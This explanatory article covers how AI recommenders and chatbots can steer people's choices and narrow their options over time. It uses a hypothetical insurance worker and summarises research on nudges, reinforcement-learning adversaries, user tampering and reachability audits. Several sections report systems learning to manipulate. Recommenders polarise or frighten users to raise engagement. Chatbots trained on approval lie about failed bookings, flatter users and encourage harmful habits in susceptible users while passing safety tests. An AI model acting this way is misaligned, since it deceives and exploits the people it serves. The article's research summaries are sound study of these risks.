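# How AI systems could nudge individual behaviour and close off options over time

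## What is a nudge, and what does it mean to lose an option?

People now make many everyday choices with the help of software that ranks, recommends or advises. A search engine ranks pages, a job site ranks vacancies, and a chatbot answers questions about whether to apply. The software doesn't forbid any option, but it can move people toward an outcome that someone else prefers. Researchers in law, behavioural science and computer science have asked how far this influence reaches and whether, over years, it could leave people with fewer real choices.

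Steering means influencing a person's choices toward an outcome the controller prefers, by any means short of force or prohibition. The controller is whoever or whatever sets the system's goal. This is usually a company, but it could be a government, a small group or, conceivably, an AI system itself.

Most of the systems discussed here are recommender systems or language models. A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts, videos, products or jobs, typically by predicting from past behaviour what that user will click on or buy. A language model is the AI system behind a chatbot, trained on large amounts of text. It can converse, advise and argue, so unlike a ranked list, it can give users reasons. Developers can train either kind by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward for some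 actions and gradually coming to favour those that bring the most reward.

Nora is a hypothetical claims processor at an insurance company. She could stay in her job, retrain as a nurse, move to another employer or become self-employed. She relies for advice on an AI assistant that her employer provides to all staff. It suggests courses and vacancies and answers her questions about pay and pensions. The employer, who is the controller in this example, would prefer that she stay, but nobody has told her that she can't leave.

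### Nudges and hypernudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. Options always reach people in some arrangement, which includes their order, their wording, the default and the effort each one takes. This arrangement is called the choice architecture. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of it that predictably alters behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) quotes their further condition that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid".

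Their usual example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. The cake is still there at the same price, but fewer people take it. The best-known kind of nudge is the default, the option that takes effect when a person does nothing. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison of organ donor registration in European countries. Registration rates were nearly 60 percentage points higher in countries that registered citizens unless they objected than in countries that asked people to sign up. Nora's assistant could use a default by pre-ticking a box that enrols her in next year's internal training scheme.

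Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, coined that term for software that can adapt a nudge to each person, unlike a cafeteria counter, which looks the same to everyone. The paper compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps gives each driver a route and recalculates it from the car's position and current traffic if the driver ignores an instruction. Neither compels anyone, but Google Maps also responds to data from its users. The driver's behaviour changes what the driver sees next, the company can store the data and use them elsewhere, and trends across all users alter the guidance each one gets. A single change to the software can also reach millions of people at once.

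(Whether a speed hump is a nudge at all is doubtful. Mills points out that ignoring one can damage the car, which is hardly cheap. The edges of the concept are soft, and this causes trouble later when researchers try to average its effects.)

Mills also argues that a hypernudge is a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback, so personalisation alone does not make one. In one American programme, students applying for financial aid received text messages that depended on how far each had got with the form. The messages were personalised, but sending them took only a short script and a fixed schedule. It is less clear that a hypernudge meets the condition that a nudge be easy to avoid. Nora can dismiss any one suggestion in a second, but her dismissal is data that shapes the next one. Mills lists avoiding the nudge among the burdens that hypernudges may place on people,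 along with understanding it and being continually experimented on.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and censorship

Nudging is one of several ways Nora's employer could try to influence her. Rational persuasion gives her reasons she can assess, such as accurate figures from the assistant showing how her pension will grow if she stays another five years. The assistant nudges her if it lists internal vacancies above external ones.

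Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often in ways the person cannot see. Suppose the assistant's records show that Nora worries about money late at night, and it picks that hour to mention how many new businesses fail. Even if the statistic is true, the assistant is manipulating Nora by mentioning it when she is likely to be worried.

Coercion uses force or threats, as when a manager threatens Nora with a ruinous reference if she resigns. Censorship is when those with power over expression or access to information block, remove or punish it. The employer would be censoring its staff if it blocked job sites on their computers and disciplined anyone who shared vacancies. Both lie outside steering as defined above. Yeung draws a similar boundary for software, based on who makes the decision. She treats a system that issues a loan decision automatically as coercive design,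 whereas a system that only guides leaves the choice with the individual.

The border between nudging and manipulation is contested. Yeung's model of an autonomous decision is one that a competent, informed person reaches by deliberating and can justify with reasons they endorse. Many nudges instead exploit mental shortcuts, and she and other critics conclude that these nudges are manipulative even when their aim is good. On that view, even arranging a cafeteria counter to influence what people choose is mildly manipulative.

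According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 article on self-regulation, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they are choosing automatically or deliberately, or whether someone tells them about the nudge. Secrecy may therefore matter less to how nudges work than critics assume, and a nudge toward staying should work best on Nora if she was already half inclined to stay. Whether it would wrong her is a separate moral question.

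### Four ways to lose an option

Nora has the option of becoming a nurse. If the college closes its evening course, she loses that option and can do nothing to get it back. If the college makes the course full-time instead, she still has the option, but she would have to give up her salary to take it, which she cannot afford to do.

She could also lose it even if nothing changed at the college. If the assistant stops mentioning the course, nursing may drop out of her consideration set, the few options a person thinks about when choosing. Or she may know about the course but no longer want it, because two years of advice about the security of her present job have changed what she hopes for. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the system serving them.

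Narrowing is a lasting reduction in the options a person can take, can afford, knows of or would consider. If Nora overlooks an option on Tuesday but finds it on Wednesday, that does not count as narrowing.

Thaler and Sunstein's definition excludes the first two losses almost word for word, because a nudge neither forbids options nor significantly changes incentives. The definition doesn't mention awareness or desire, so a controller could use only nudges and still leave Nora with an option that never crosses her mind. A defender of the definition might reply that it already covers this case by requiring a nudge to be easy to avoid, since an option she has never heard of is not easy to choose. That seems right for a prompt that she can see and dismiss, but it is less convincing for an omission, which gives her nothing to dismiss. Yeung's example is web search, where a person is free to read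 hundreds of thousands of results but is likely to open only those on the first page or two.

The losses also differ in how easy they are to establish. A closed course or a higher fee leaves a public record, but forgetting and disinterest happen in Nora's head, and others may notice them before she does. Disinterest is harder to judge than forgetting because people often give up ambitions for good reasons. Perhaps Nora heard an honest account of night shifts and was relieved to drop nursing. Counting her remaining options will not show whether that happened or the assistant wore her down. To tell, one would have to know what caused the change and whether she would endorse it if she also knew the cause.

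### How strong are ordinary nudges?

Much of this would have little practical importance if nudges barely worked. Researchers have studied the strength of nudges extensively and disagree about it. Most of the studies use Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the average outcomes of the nudged and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals differ). If the data follow a bell curve, *d* = 0.43 would put the average nudged person above about 67 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent at *d* = 0.

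Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants. They first reported an average effect size of 0.45, then corrected it to 0.43 across 447 effects. Changing the structure of a choice worked better than supplying information or reminders, and defaults averaged 0.62 in the first version. Effects varied so widely that the researchers expected about 15 percent of nudges to backfire.

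They also found that small studies reported bigger effects than large ones, a warning sign of publication bias, in which studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data by averaging several models of this bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. The average effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study. These results are less conclusive than the title may suggest. In the first analysis, the data supported an average effect and no average effect almost equally, and in the second they weakly favoured an effect. The evidence against an effect was strong for nudges that supply information but inconclusive for those that change the structure of the choice. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022),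 in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08, though they named defaults as an exception.

Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #1* that these averages are meaningless, even after correction for bias. They looked up the most extreme studies in the pool. The largest food effect, *d* = 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more of it. The researcher who ran that study told them that it involved no nudge. Simmons and his colleagues object to averaging such a result with the effect of relabelling a vegetarian dish.

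Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes a more technical objection. About 91 percent of the observed effects are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve, so centring that curve near zero implies a large number of unpublished negative results. The data cannot show whether those results exist. Using only the positive results and adjusting for selection, the paper estimates an average effect of 0.37, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.60. It concedes that this answers a narrower question. An average over results picked for being positive was always likely to be above zero, so it cannot show that a typical nudge works, though it does suggest that a good number of nudges do.

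A complete set of trials, including unpublished ones, gives a more reliable measure of how well nudges work. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) uses the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that run behavioural trials for federal and local government. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of 17.2 percent. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. The academic trials were far smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that an academic trial without a significant result had only about a one in ten chance of being published. Adjusting for this selective publication reduced the academic average to 3.2 points. The government nudges were also weaker types,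 mostly letters and emails, and the comparison left out changes to default options.

Newer syntheses have not settled the dispute. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports the results of Hu and colleagues (2025), who combined 14 earlier meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. They found an average effect size of 0.27, which became 0.29 under one correction for bias and 0.004 under another, though they warn that the second can overcorrect. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) also included financial incentives and training in decision skills, and its average fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. Reviews of narrower fields are less favourable to nudging. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* pooled 89 studies of health messages about what other people do, and found moderate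 evidence of no effect after allowing for publication bias. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about climate.

An ordinary nudge probably does little, typically raising take-up of a public service by a percentage point or two, while defaults can do much more. But the average nudge is a poor guide to what a persistent controller could achieve. DellaVigna and Linos note that an agency can test several versions and adopt the best, so their figure of 1.4 points understates what the agency could achieve. A hypernudge could in principle do the same testing continuously and separately for each person. Yeung considers such systems extremely powerful, but she argues this from their design, and trials of letters and cafeteria layouts can neither confirm nor refute it. Even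 1.4 points adds up across a population. If that effect carried over from government letters to career decisions, which none of these trials tested, a nudge toward staying in a job would keep about 140 extra people in a workforce of 10,000.

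## How can an AI system learn to steer a person's choices?

A hypernudge depends on finding out which push works on which person. Engineers have developed ways to do this in stages, each for ordinary commercial reasons. Only the last stage trains a system on a score that it can raise by changing people as well as by serving them.

### From predicting a click to planning ahead

The simplest recommenders only predict how a user will respond to an item. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes the usual starting point, a table showing which users clicked on or rated which items. To guess whether Nora will open an article about nursing, the software looks at how other users responded to it and gives more weight to those whose histories resemble hers. Newer systems train a model on features of the user and the item to estimate the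 probability that she will click.

The software then ranks the items by computing a probability for each one and putting the highest at the top. This already influences Nora, because she is more likely to open what she sees first, but each score depends only on how she is likely to behave today.

Old records can't be used to predict reliably how Nora would respond to a headline she hasn't seen, so the system's next step is to experiment. A method called a multi-armed bandit tries several variants, counts the successes of each and uses the most successful one increasingly often. If Nora's employer counts a success whenever she applies for an internal vacancy, the bandit will find the wording and time of day that make her most likely to apply. That is steering, and it could be manipulation if the winning variant exploits her worries about money. But a simple bandit treats each day as a separate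 trial, so an item that fails today gets no credit for making tomorrow's item more successful.

Reinforcement learning supplies that credit. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training favours policies with a high total reward over time:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

R₀ is today's reward and R₁ is tomorrow's. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, so at γ = 0 only today's reward counts.

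Suppose the assistant shows Nora one item a day for 30 days and earns a point for each click. She clicks on 35 percent of items about nursing, 30 percent of internal vacancies and 10 percent of articles about redundancies at other firms. Suppose also that ten redundancy articles would frighten her enough to raise her click rate on internal vacancies to 60 percent. Showing her nursing items every day would get 10.5 clicks on average, while ten days of redundancy articles followed by 20 days of internal vacancies would get 13. A system that ranks items by the chance of a click today would never choose the second plan, because it begins with ten days of items she mostly ignores. A system that counts clicks on all 30 days equally would favour it, even though nobody told the system to frighten her.

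Whether steering brings the system more reward depends on how far ahead it plans. With γ = 0.9, the nursing plan scores 3.4 points and the frightening plan 2.5, so the system does better without steering. With γ = 0.99, the frightening plan scores higher, at 10.8 against 9.1. (The click rates are invented.) The system has an incentive to steer only if its recommendations can change the person, the change brings more reward later, and training gives enough weight to that later reward.

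### An adversary trained against a model of people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed that a system trained in this way could steer real people in a simple task. The task came from a competition to bias people's choices, announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A participant chooses between two squares 100 times, and after each choice sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, a hidden program decides whether to put a reward behind the left square, the right, both or neither. It must put exactly 25 rewards behind each square over the session, so neither square is better overall.

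Dezfouli and his colleagues built a program, which they call the adversary, to make people prefer one square, the target. Training it on live participants would have taken far too many sessions, so they first trained a small neural network to stand in for people. They used records of 484 people who had done the task without the adversary, and the network learned to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. The researchers then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against it, giving the adversary a point whenever the simulated person picked the target.

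Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 new people recruited online. These participants chose the target 70 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent one might expect from equal rewards. The effect was smaller than with the simulated people, who had chosen the target 76.4 percent of the time.

The tactic relied on participants seeing only the outcome of the square they picked, so they did not notice the rewards they missed behind the other square. The adversary began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once a person had settled on it, the adversary placed rewards behind the other square when that person was unlikely to pick it, using up the quota of 25. It also rewarded the target less often, saving some rewards for later, and briefly increased them again if the person switched. Some people tended to try the other square once, find nothing and return to the target. For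 them, the adversary placed a reward behind the other square just after they had left it.

The adversary depended on a good model of its subjects. When the version trained on human data was run against a simple learning algorithm, the bias fell to 55.2 percent. The version trained on that algorithm produced a bias of only 58.1 percent against the simulated humans.

A designer who understands people can do equally well without machine learning. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the program that won the competition, which tested all its entries on 3,521 people. The researchers wrote the program's rules by hand, on the theory that people like regularity. It rewarded the target side in an easily noticed rhythm, broke the rhythm when a participant tried the other side, and resumed it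 when they came back. Participants chose the target 69.8 percent of the time. As they stopped trying the other side, the program could hide more rewards there, and when they occasionally tried it and found nothing, that seemed to confirm that it was worse. The preference cost them money, since people who split their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average and the rest earned 24.6.

These effects are large compared with the one or two percentage points that DellaVigna and Linos found for government nudges, but the two settings have little in common. Participants in the experiment start with no preference between the squares, a wrong choice costs them a cent, and the program controls everything they learn. Nora already has wishes of her own, a good deal at stake, and friends who can tell her what nursing is like.

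Dezfouli and his colleagues also tried two other tasks. In one, participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared, and it had no access to participants' responses. It spread them through the session but put more toward the end, when people make more mistakes. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the symbols in random order.

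The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round a participant received 20 units and could send any part of them to the adversary. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. The researchers trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously early on, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. They used the same method to train another version to make the two players' totals equal, and it produced a smaller gap between them than random repayments did.

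The original networks are hard to interpret. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with networks of four internal units, small enough to map. The map shows where a person's leaning would settle if the same outcome kept recurring. Under an adversary, the leaning that followed repeated failure to win changed sign, from −0.24 to +1.11. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary reshapes how people respond in general, rather than tipping choices one at a time. A person's map before the manipulation predicted their susceptibility (a correlation of −0.60), and 36 percent of people resisted. The researchers propose fitting such a network to each user's activity log and flagging anyone whose responses drift outside the normal range. Researchers can establish that range in a laboratory by running the task without an adversary, but an auditor would struggle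 to find an unsteered comparison group on a commercial platform, where every user already sees a tuned feed.

### Making people easier to satisfy

Dezfouli's adversary steered people's choices because its designers gave it a target. A recommender might change people even without a target, because some people are easier to please than others. For example, there may be more material for some tastes, or people with strong tastes may click more reliably than people with mild ones.

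*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models this formally. A list of numbers uₜ represents the user's preferences at time t, and another list xₜ represents the item they choose. The engagement from that item is the dot product uₜ · xₜ, which is large when the item matches the preferences. At each step the recommender shows several items, the user picks one, and the user's internal state then changes, depending partly on the items shown.

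A myopic recommender, meaning one that doesn't plan ahead, maximises the engagement expected from the current step. One that plans ahead maximises the expected sum:

u₁ · x₁ + u₂ · x₂ + u₃ · x₃ + …

The system can raise this sum by choosing items that fit the user. But later values of u depend on earlier selections, so it can also raise the sum by moving the user toward preferences that are easier to fit. The formula counts gains from both methods equally. Even if the system completely overwrote a user's preferences, it would score well as long as the user stayed engaged.

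Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, who adapted their tastes to what they expected the system to offer. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. Reinforcement learning drove the whole group toward one such region. Total engagement reached 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the myopic recommender. The researchers then scored the chosen items by the preferences users had held at the start. On that measure the myopic system earned 1.99 and the planning system −0.08, so by the users' original tastes its selections were worth nothing. (A penalty on such shifts reduced them considerably, at some cost in engagement.)

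The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far. A system can therefore change people without any incentive to do so, as a by-product of showing them what they already tend to click. Planning adds a reward for the change itself, so training will reinforce behaviour that enlarges it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, distinguish between a system that could learn to raise its reward by changing users' opinions and one that does so. They draw a causal diagram and look for a path from a recommendation, through the user's hidden opinions, to a later reward. If the system can raise its reward along such a path, user tampering is "learnable", but the system won't necessarily do it. A system "exploits" tampering only if it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations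 had no effect on opinions. This second test is clear but hard to apply outside a simulation, since nobody can train a real platform's recommender under that condition.

In their simulation, a recommender chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article to show each user on each of 30 turns. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. The researchers programmed partisan users to become more partisan when shown articles from the opposing side, citing studies of social media that found such an effect. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.

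For left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases. The recommender first showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of user. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked but which hardened their views. For roughly the second half of the session, it showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right reversed. Centrists, whose opinions it could not usefully change, got articles that suited them. The pattern also appeared with types of user absent from its training.

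Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a crude alternative that recommended sources at random for ten turns, then stuck with whichever had done best, and found that it earned similar rewards. A company could therefore have had nearly the same engagement without deliberately polarising anyone, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising policy. Reinforcement learning favours a policy with even a slight advantage in reward, and the reward included no penalty for the harm.

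In both simulations, the researchers let the system change preferences and earn more reward by doing so. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where the incentive would operate, and that not every real setting will be like it. The results show that standard training methods find such an opportunity when it exists, but not how often it exists or how large it is among real people.

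### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot can influence people more directly than a ranked list, because it writes what they read. Developers can also easily collect thumbs-up ratings to use as a reward in training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated versions of this feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot toward the replies with the best ratings and away from those with the worst.

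The researchers set up four situations. Users discussed a temptation such as drug use, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, raised political questions, or asked for help with a booking. The booking tool always failed, and users tended to react badly when told, so within a few rounds the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to encourage users who were looking for an excuse to take drugs, to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and to agree with political views however extreme.

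At first every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic. In the drug and temptation conversations, the researchers therefore had most users respond well to honest advice and made only a few "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged their bad habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. It still did this when the background did not describe them as gullible. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, presumably because the tests contained nothing resembling a gameable user.

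The obvious remedies worked only partly. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is closer to a nudge than a lie, and harder for a filter to catch.

The fullest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), found less uniform results. The researchers trained 11 models of different sizes in three of these situations, with half the users gameable, and measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the rest. When the instructions cast the chatbot as a therapist, larger models exploited gameable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). When the instructions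 called it just a helpful assistant and it had to infer susceptibility from the user's writing style, larger models exploited them more (+0.81 for advice and +0.72 for politics). When the researchers added the therapist role to the advice setting, the link between size and exploitation disappeared. Larger models seem better at detecting both cues to be careful and cues that a user craves approval.

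Two models without safety training exploited users heavily even in the therapist setting, so the protection there came from safety training and not from size alone. Some models earned high ratings in safer ways than exploitation, and asking the user a question raised the rating in both advice settings. But the models' behaviour before training did little to predict which would exploit users.

Nobody in these experiments set out to train a system to manipulate people, but Sparr shows that whoever controls a recommender could do so deliberately. He trained simulated recommenders with rewards chosen to push political opinion in a particular direction, though he adds that his thesis is not meant to prove that this happens now.

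Williams and colleagues rewarded only approval, and the lying and targeting resulted from that training. Nora's employer might likewise require only that the assistant get high ratings from staff. If staff rate reassurance about their current jobs above an honest account of retraining, the assistant could learn to keep them in those jobs without anyone at the company intending it.

### Do deployed systems do this?

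Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, and a language model playing a person may be easier or harder to fool than a real person. Dezfouli and his colleagues steered real people, but only in a game involving squares. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested conversations with real people. Chatbots instructed to manipulate moved them toward harmful financial options in 61.4 percent of cases, compared with 28.3 percent for a neutral chatbot. Williams and colleagues ran no trial with real users, citing cost and ethics. They point instead to work by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers are right.

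Companies do train on real users' reactions. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender that learns by reinforcement from user feedback. In live tests, this training raised watch time by 0.61 percent and time spent in the app by 0.30 percent. The report argues that real feedback reflects real preferences, so it leaves less room for gaming the reward than a model of user preferences does. The chatbot experiments give reason to doubt this, because the system in them learned to game the feedback itself. Watch time could equally rise because a recommender serves people better or because it changes them.

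Some developers have recognised this problem and limited how they use approval signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in commercial use, reports that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict approval learns to favour flattery. The chatbot's developers decided not to optimise that signal directly by reinforcement learning, but they still use it as one score among several when ranking candidate replies.

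Outsiders know little about how far ahead deployed systems plan. This matters most for slow kinds of steering, such as reshaping someone's tastes over months, which requires training that credits today's action with a reward much later. Williams and colleagues tried planning up to ten steps ahead, but the training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The lying and flattery they observed needed only one or two turns of conversation, which is well within reach of current methods.

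## How can small pushes leave a person with fewer options?

A nudge narrows Nora's options only if some of its effect lasts. It could have a lasting effect on what the assistant shows her, which options she thinks of, the commitments she makes, her skills and contacts, her tastes, or what colleges and employers offer. Researchers have tested the first on real rating data and modelled several others in simulations. The account below of commitments, skills and contacts is reasoning from ordinary cases, without experiments to support it.

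### How an option drops away

Suppose Nora ignores three articles about nursing in a busy week. A system that ranks by predicted clicks will lower its estimate of her interest and move nursing further down the list. Downranking means placing an item so low that few people see it. A college still runs its nursing course, and Nora could find it by searching.

A person who has not seen an option for some months may no longer think to search for it. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a simulation of shoppers and music listeners. When a simulated person chooses without help, they pick only from items they are aware of. Of these items, 40 percent are popular among all users, 40 percent are the person's own past choices and 20 percent are unfamiliar items drawn at random. These proportions are assumptions, but they show how past choices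 can limit what a person thinks of next.

Meanwhile, Nora makes commitments based on the options she does consider. She accepts a bonus that she must repay if she leaves within two years. She earns an internal certificate that other employers don't recognise, and the assistant stores her work history in a form she can't take with her. On social platforms, people can likewise keep following accounts after the algorithm that suggested them is no longer in use. Each of Nora's commitments may be a good deal when she makes it, but together they make it harder for her to leave.

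Other options disappear simply because time passes. Nora has a biology qualification, but the college accepts it only if it is less than five years old. She has a friend who works on a hospital ward and could tell her about the work, but they lose touch. The assistant can leave her with fewer options just by keeping her from acting until these things happen, without causing either of them.

Her tastes may also adapt, so that she comes to prefer the insurance work she does and reads about every day.

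Finally, suppliers may stop offering what few people choose. If thousands of workers use similar assistants and few of them apply for the evening course, the college may cancel it. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) raises this possibility for entertainment. Amazon and Netflix use data on what their customers consume to decide what to produce, so recommendations could eventually change what is available. The paper's simulation does not test this conjecture. If it is right, Nora could lose the course even if she had never used the assistant.

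### What could a user still get the system to show?

*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) presents a way to measure the first kind of loss, based on what a recommender could show a user who behaved differently. An item is reachable for a user if some allowed change to the user's ratings would make the system recommend it. The allowed changes depend on the site, which might let people edit old ratings or only rate new items. A user's recourse is the percentage of unseen items that the user can reach. The availability of a catalogue is the percentage of its items that at least one user can reach.

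A recommender can make an item unreachable without anyone deciding to hide it. Many recommenders use matrix factorisation, which represents each user and item as a short list of numbers and scores each user-item pair by the dot product of their lists. Suppose the assistant describes jobs by their amounts of patient care and paperwork. Nursing is (1, 0), claims processing is (0, 1) and reviewing medical claims is (0.5, 0.5). Whatever numbers the system holds for Nora, the reviewing job's score is the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. If the assistant shows only the top job, no ratings from Nora will make it suggest reviewing medical claims, the job that combines her experience with her interest in medicine.

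Dean and colleagues prove that if each item is a point in space, a system that recommends one item at a time can recommend only the items at the corners of the smallest convex shape enclosing all the points. Showing more items at once expands the set of items the system can ever recommend. In their experiments, describing each item with more numbers also expanded it.

The availability test used 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. When the system described each film with 16 numbers, about 60 percent of the films passed the test for people who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99 percent passed. The test can miss reachable films, so these figures are minimums. The films that failed tended to have fewer and lower ratings. If the system never recommends them, they will probably collect few new ratings, which could keep them out of reach.

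The researchers also looked at 100 users and the 1,000 most-rated films. When users could edit their old ratings, those with longer histories had more recourse. When they could only react to new recommendations, those with longer histories had slightly less, because the fixed ratings made their profiles harder to change. An assistant that kept every click Nora made and gave her no way to edit the record could therefore become harder to redirect over the years.

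Some recommenders choose partly at random, so an item may have a small chance of appearing instead of being simply in or out of reach. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extend the definition to these systems. For user u and item i, they calculate

ρ\*(u, i) = max over a of P(the system recommends i to u after action a)

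where a is any set of ratings the site lets the user give. This is the best chance the user could achieve. A low value reveals a limit built into the system, since no behaviour by the user would overcome it. A high value is weaker evidence of freedom, because the user would have to find the right ratings, and Nora is unlikely to do that for a job she has forgotten.

Curmei and colleagues audited models trained on film, music and news data. On the film data, they compared matrix factorisation with a nearest-neighbour model, which scores an item from the user's ratings of similar items. Both models favoured films with high average ratings. The correlation between a film's average rating and its chance of recommendation was 0.87 for matrix factorisation and 0.95 for the nearest-neighbour model. The researchers then calculated the correlation if users did everything they could to bring up each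 film. It fell to 0.57 for matrix factorisation but only to 0.94 for the nearest-neighbour model, so users of the second model could do almost nothing about the bias. (When the researchers defined popularity by the number of ratings instead, they found no clear bias.)

Curmei and colleagues prove that a matrix factorisation model can make every item reachable without becoming less accurate, provided that users can rate enough different items and give any number as a rating. Adding one suitably chosen number to each item's description achieves this and leaves every predicted rating unchanged.

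Later work allows for several rounds of interaction. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that users could reach more items when they had five rounds to change their ratings instead of one. But other people's ratings could also disturb a user's recommendations more over the longer period. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether a system responds when users tell it directly what they want, which is closer to what Nora would try.

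The reachability audits used models trained on public data, mostly about films. They show that ordinary methods can put items out of a user's reach, but not how often this happens on commercial platforms or job sites.

### When a system trains on choices it has shaped

Recommenders usually retrain on new data, and that data depends on what the system showed before. Suppose Nora has a 30 percent chance of clicking on any nursing article or internal vacancy she sees. If the assistant shows her 10 nursing articles and 90 vacancies, she will click on about 3 articles and 27 vacancies. A system that counts clicks without adjusting for how many of each it showed would rate her interest in vacancies nine times as high as her interest in nursing articles.

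The next round depends on how the system uses the counts. If it divides the 100 places in proportion to clicks, nursing keeps its 10 places and the mistake persists without growing. If it gives the most-clicked option extra weight, for example by using the squares of the counts, nursing gets about one place. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's output becomes evidence for more of the same output.

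Chaney and colleagues simulated such loops with 100 users whose preferences never changed. They compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained after every round of choices. They measured how alike users became by pairing similar users and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. With a single training, this overlap rose slightly above what ideal recommendations would have produced, then fell back. With repeated training, it kept rising, but users did not benefit correspondingly more from their choices. The users who benefited least also tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to those of similar users.

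People can therefore end up with choices that suit them less well even if their tastes stay fixed. But people can become more alike without losing options, as Nora and a colleague would if they both discovered the same new career.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change as well. Their simulated user saw 5 items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. For about half the items, a click slightly raised the user's interest and ignoring the item lowered it. For the rest, the effect was reversed. The items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items under every recommender except one that chose at random. The user's interests drifted faster under systems that knew them exactly than under systems that had to learn them. Recommenders that kept trying unfamiliar items slowed the drift, and could stop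 it if they had a steady supply of new items.

The narrowing follows from the assumption that exposure to something keeps increasing a person's interest in it. Jiang and colleagues also consider a simpler version of the model in which interest returns to a settled level, as it might if people tire of what they see too often. In that version, interest does not grow without limit. They acknowledge that designers usually don't know how real users' interests change. Their model shows what would happen to Nora if exposure to insurance made her like it more and more, but not whether exposure would have that effect.

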